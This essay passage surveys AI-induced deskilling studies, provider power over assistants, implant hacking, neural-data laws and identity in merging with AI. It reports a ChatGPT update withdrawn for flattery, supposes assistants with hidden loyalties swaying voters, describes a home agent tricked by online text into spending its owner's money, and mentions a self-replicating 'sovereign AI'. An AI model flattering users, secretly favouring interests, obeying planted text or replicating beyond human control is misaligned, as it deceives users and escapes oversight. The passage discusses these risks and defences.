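In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of a few minutes of AI help. In their second experiment, everyone worked through 11 fraction problems, and about half of the participants, chosen at random, were given GPT-5. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People who had been given GPT-5 solved 71% of these, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 77%.

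| Group | People | Solved without AI | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly asked the AI for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Asked for hints or explanations | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Had the AI but did not use it | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Never had the AI | 277 | 77% | 7% |

All the groups had done about equally well on a test beforehand. But people chose how to use the AI, and their pay did not depend on getting anything right, so those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task. The same weakness affects a study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), in which people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not.

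The evidence of lasting loss is weaker. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) warns that experiments like these do not show that people permanently lose a skill. A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), casts further doubt on the disputed finding about doctors and colonoscopies. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found at least one sizeable growth in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped.

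The two studies can be compared using odds ratios, where 1 means no change. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives an odds ratio of 0.69 for the earlier study, in Poland. The ratio for the experienced Norwegian doctors was 0.93 (95% range 0.76 to 1.12), so a loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely for them. However, the studies counted different kinds of growth, and the Norwegian trial had no comparison group that never used AI.

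How people use AI probably matters more than whether they have it. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes the philosopher Andy Clark's idea of "extended cognitive hygiene", the habit of choosing carefully which mental work to hand over. For someone who wants to be able to disconnect, this could mean regularly working without the AI in the few areas where they most need to judge its advice.

### What the provider can do

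A person may direct their assistant and still depend on the company that runs it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper from an AI company, separates two kinds of power over an agent. The user gives the agent a mandate, or permission to act for them, and can withdraw it. The owner, which for most assistants today is a company, keeps the agent running and can shut it down.

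The company can also change the assistant. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it had made the chatbot too flattering. That August it replaced several older models with GPT-5, then brought one back for paying customers after many users complained. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that if an AI is part of how someone thinks, restricting it restricts their thinking, so the company should have a reason in proportion to what it takes away. This demand is fair, but companies should still change an assistant when it needs fixing, as OpenAI did to stop the flattery.

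Dependence lets a provider raise its prices. Suppose moving to a new assistant would cost a self-employed accountant $6,000 in lost work while it learned her clients and habits. Her current provider could charge $100 a month more than its rivals for five years before switching would have saved her money.

The provider also holds a record of its users' worries and plans, and others may demand that record. In 2025 an American court made OpenAI keep users' chats for months, including deleted ones, as possible evidence in a copyright case.

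Hidden loyalties would be the hardest of these powers to detect. If an assistant used by 50 million voters swayed one in a hundred, it would change 500,000 votes. Each voter would see only a few ordinary conversations, so outsiders would have to compare answers across many users to find the pattern.

### Power over an implant

These problems are more serious when the device is inside someone's head. The American company Second Sight ran short of money and stopped supporting its retinal implants, leaving more than 350 people with devices that nobody would reliably repair.

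Hackers are another danger. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration announced a recall of about 465,000 pacemakers so that doctors could update their software. The update fixed flaws that could have let a nearby attacker change how a pacemaker controlled the heart, although nobody was known to have used them. An attacker who broke into an implant that only reads the brain could steal signals or send false commands to a computer. If the implant also stimulated the brain, the attacker might change what its user felt or did. A physical off switch that no remote command could override would reduce this risk, as long as the user could safely go without the implant.

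### Loyal agents and local assistants

Lawyers and doctors also learn secrets they could exploit, so the law requires them to put their clients' and patients' interests first. Governments could place a similar duty on companies that provide personal AI. It would clearly forbid some things, such as secretly favouring whichever product paid the company most.

What loyalty requires is less clear when people enjoy advice that harms them. An assistant that always does what its user wants may end up writing every message they send to their partner. If it refuses for their own good, the company that runs it is deciding what is good for them. Users could settle some of these conflicts in advance, for example by telling the assistant during a calm moment never to write personal messages for them.

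People can avoid much of the provider's power by running an open model on their own computer. In Ferreira's terms, they then hold both the mandate and the off switch. Buterin described his own attempt in *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, but warned readers against copying his tools on the assumption that they were secure. The owner of a local assistant has to protect it from attack, and the assistant could still have a hidden loyalty from its original training.

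Strangers can still trick an agent that runs at home. Civic AI's *AI with us* gives the example of an agent that holds its owner's private key, the secret code that controls their digital money, so that it can pay for coffee. Something it reads on the internet might fool it into spending far more. Owners can reduce the risk by setting a spending limit and making the agent get approval from them or a second model for anything unusual.

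### Suits and independent life

Buterin wants developers to build what he calls "mecha suits for the human mind", which their users still direct, rather than independent, self-replicating forms of intelligent life, according to Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin sounds alarm on AI balancing risks with revolutionary potential*. He fears that people will permanently lose power if developers build only the independent kind. In 2026 the developer Sigil announced an AI that he said could pay its own way, improve itself and replicate without a human. Buterin replied, "Bro, this is wrong," according to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate*.

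This distinction is useful to designers because it favours tools that stop when their user stops, but it does not determine who controls the suit. The manufacturer might be able to steer it remotely, or the wearer might let it walk by itself because that is faster. A suit that usually walked by itself would be close to the independent AI that Buterin opposes, even with a person inside.

### Laws on neural data

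Some governments have begun to protect brain data. Chile added protection for brain activity to its constitution in 2021. Two years later its supreme court ordered the headset maker Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data. In 2024 Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data.

These laws leave two large gaps. First, California's definition excludes anything a company infers from information that does not come from the nervous system, so a long record of chats with an AI gets only the protection that other personal data has. Yet that record may reveal far more about a person's thoughts than a headset can today. Second, privacy laws mainly govern what companies collect from the brain, so they offer little protection against a device that changes what someone wants.

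### Would it still be the same person?

Someone could approve every step of merging with AI and still not survive it. In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider considers a person who replaces parts of their brain with chips, one after another. If chips cannot support consciousness, the person's experience would fade while their behaviour stayed the same. Even if chips can be conscious, after enough changes the result might be a different person. It isn't obvious when this would happen, so a person who merged with AI to survive could end their own life without knowing it.

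Supporters of merging can reply that people survive through psychological continuity, the persistence of their memories, intentions and character over time. The body already replaces much of its material without ending anyone's life. Clark and Chalmers use a similar idea to defend an extended self. They argue that a self made up only of what a person is thinking right now would have too little to connect it with its past. On this view, replacing a brain piece by piece is safe if every step preserves psychological continuity.

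Small losses can add up, however. Suppose each upgrade keeps 99% of whatever is left of someone's original memories and traits. After 100 upgrades they would have 37% of them (0.99¹⁰⁰), and after 500 less than 1%. Each stage would still connect closely with the one before, so the theory implies that the same person is there at the end. Its supporters can point out that an 80-year-old has also lost most of what they were at five. But upgrades could cause this change in a few months, and a company might choose the new traits.

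If two computers ran the same upload, both copies would continue the original person's memories equally well, but they could not both be that person. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that continuity matters more than strict identity. This may satisfy someone who wants their projects and relationships to continue, but not someone who uploads because they are afraid to die.

When a device changes what someone wants, it is unclear which of their wishes should count. In 2004 Dutch doctors described a man with severe Parkinson's disease whose brain stimulator let him move but made him manic. When they turned it off, he was calm but could not leave his bed. They judged him capable of deciding in that state, so they asked him then, and he chose to have it turned back on and live in a psychiatric hospital. This was possible because he could still think clearly without the device. Someone who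 had replaced much of their brain with an AI could not be asked in the same way, because switching off the AI would also switch off much of the person.
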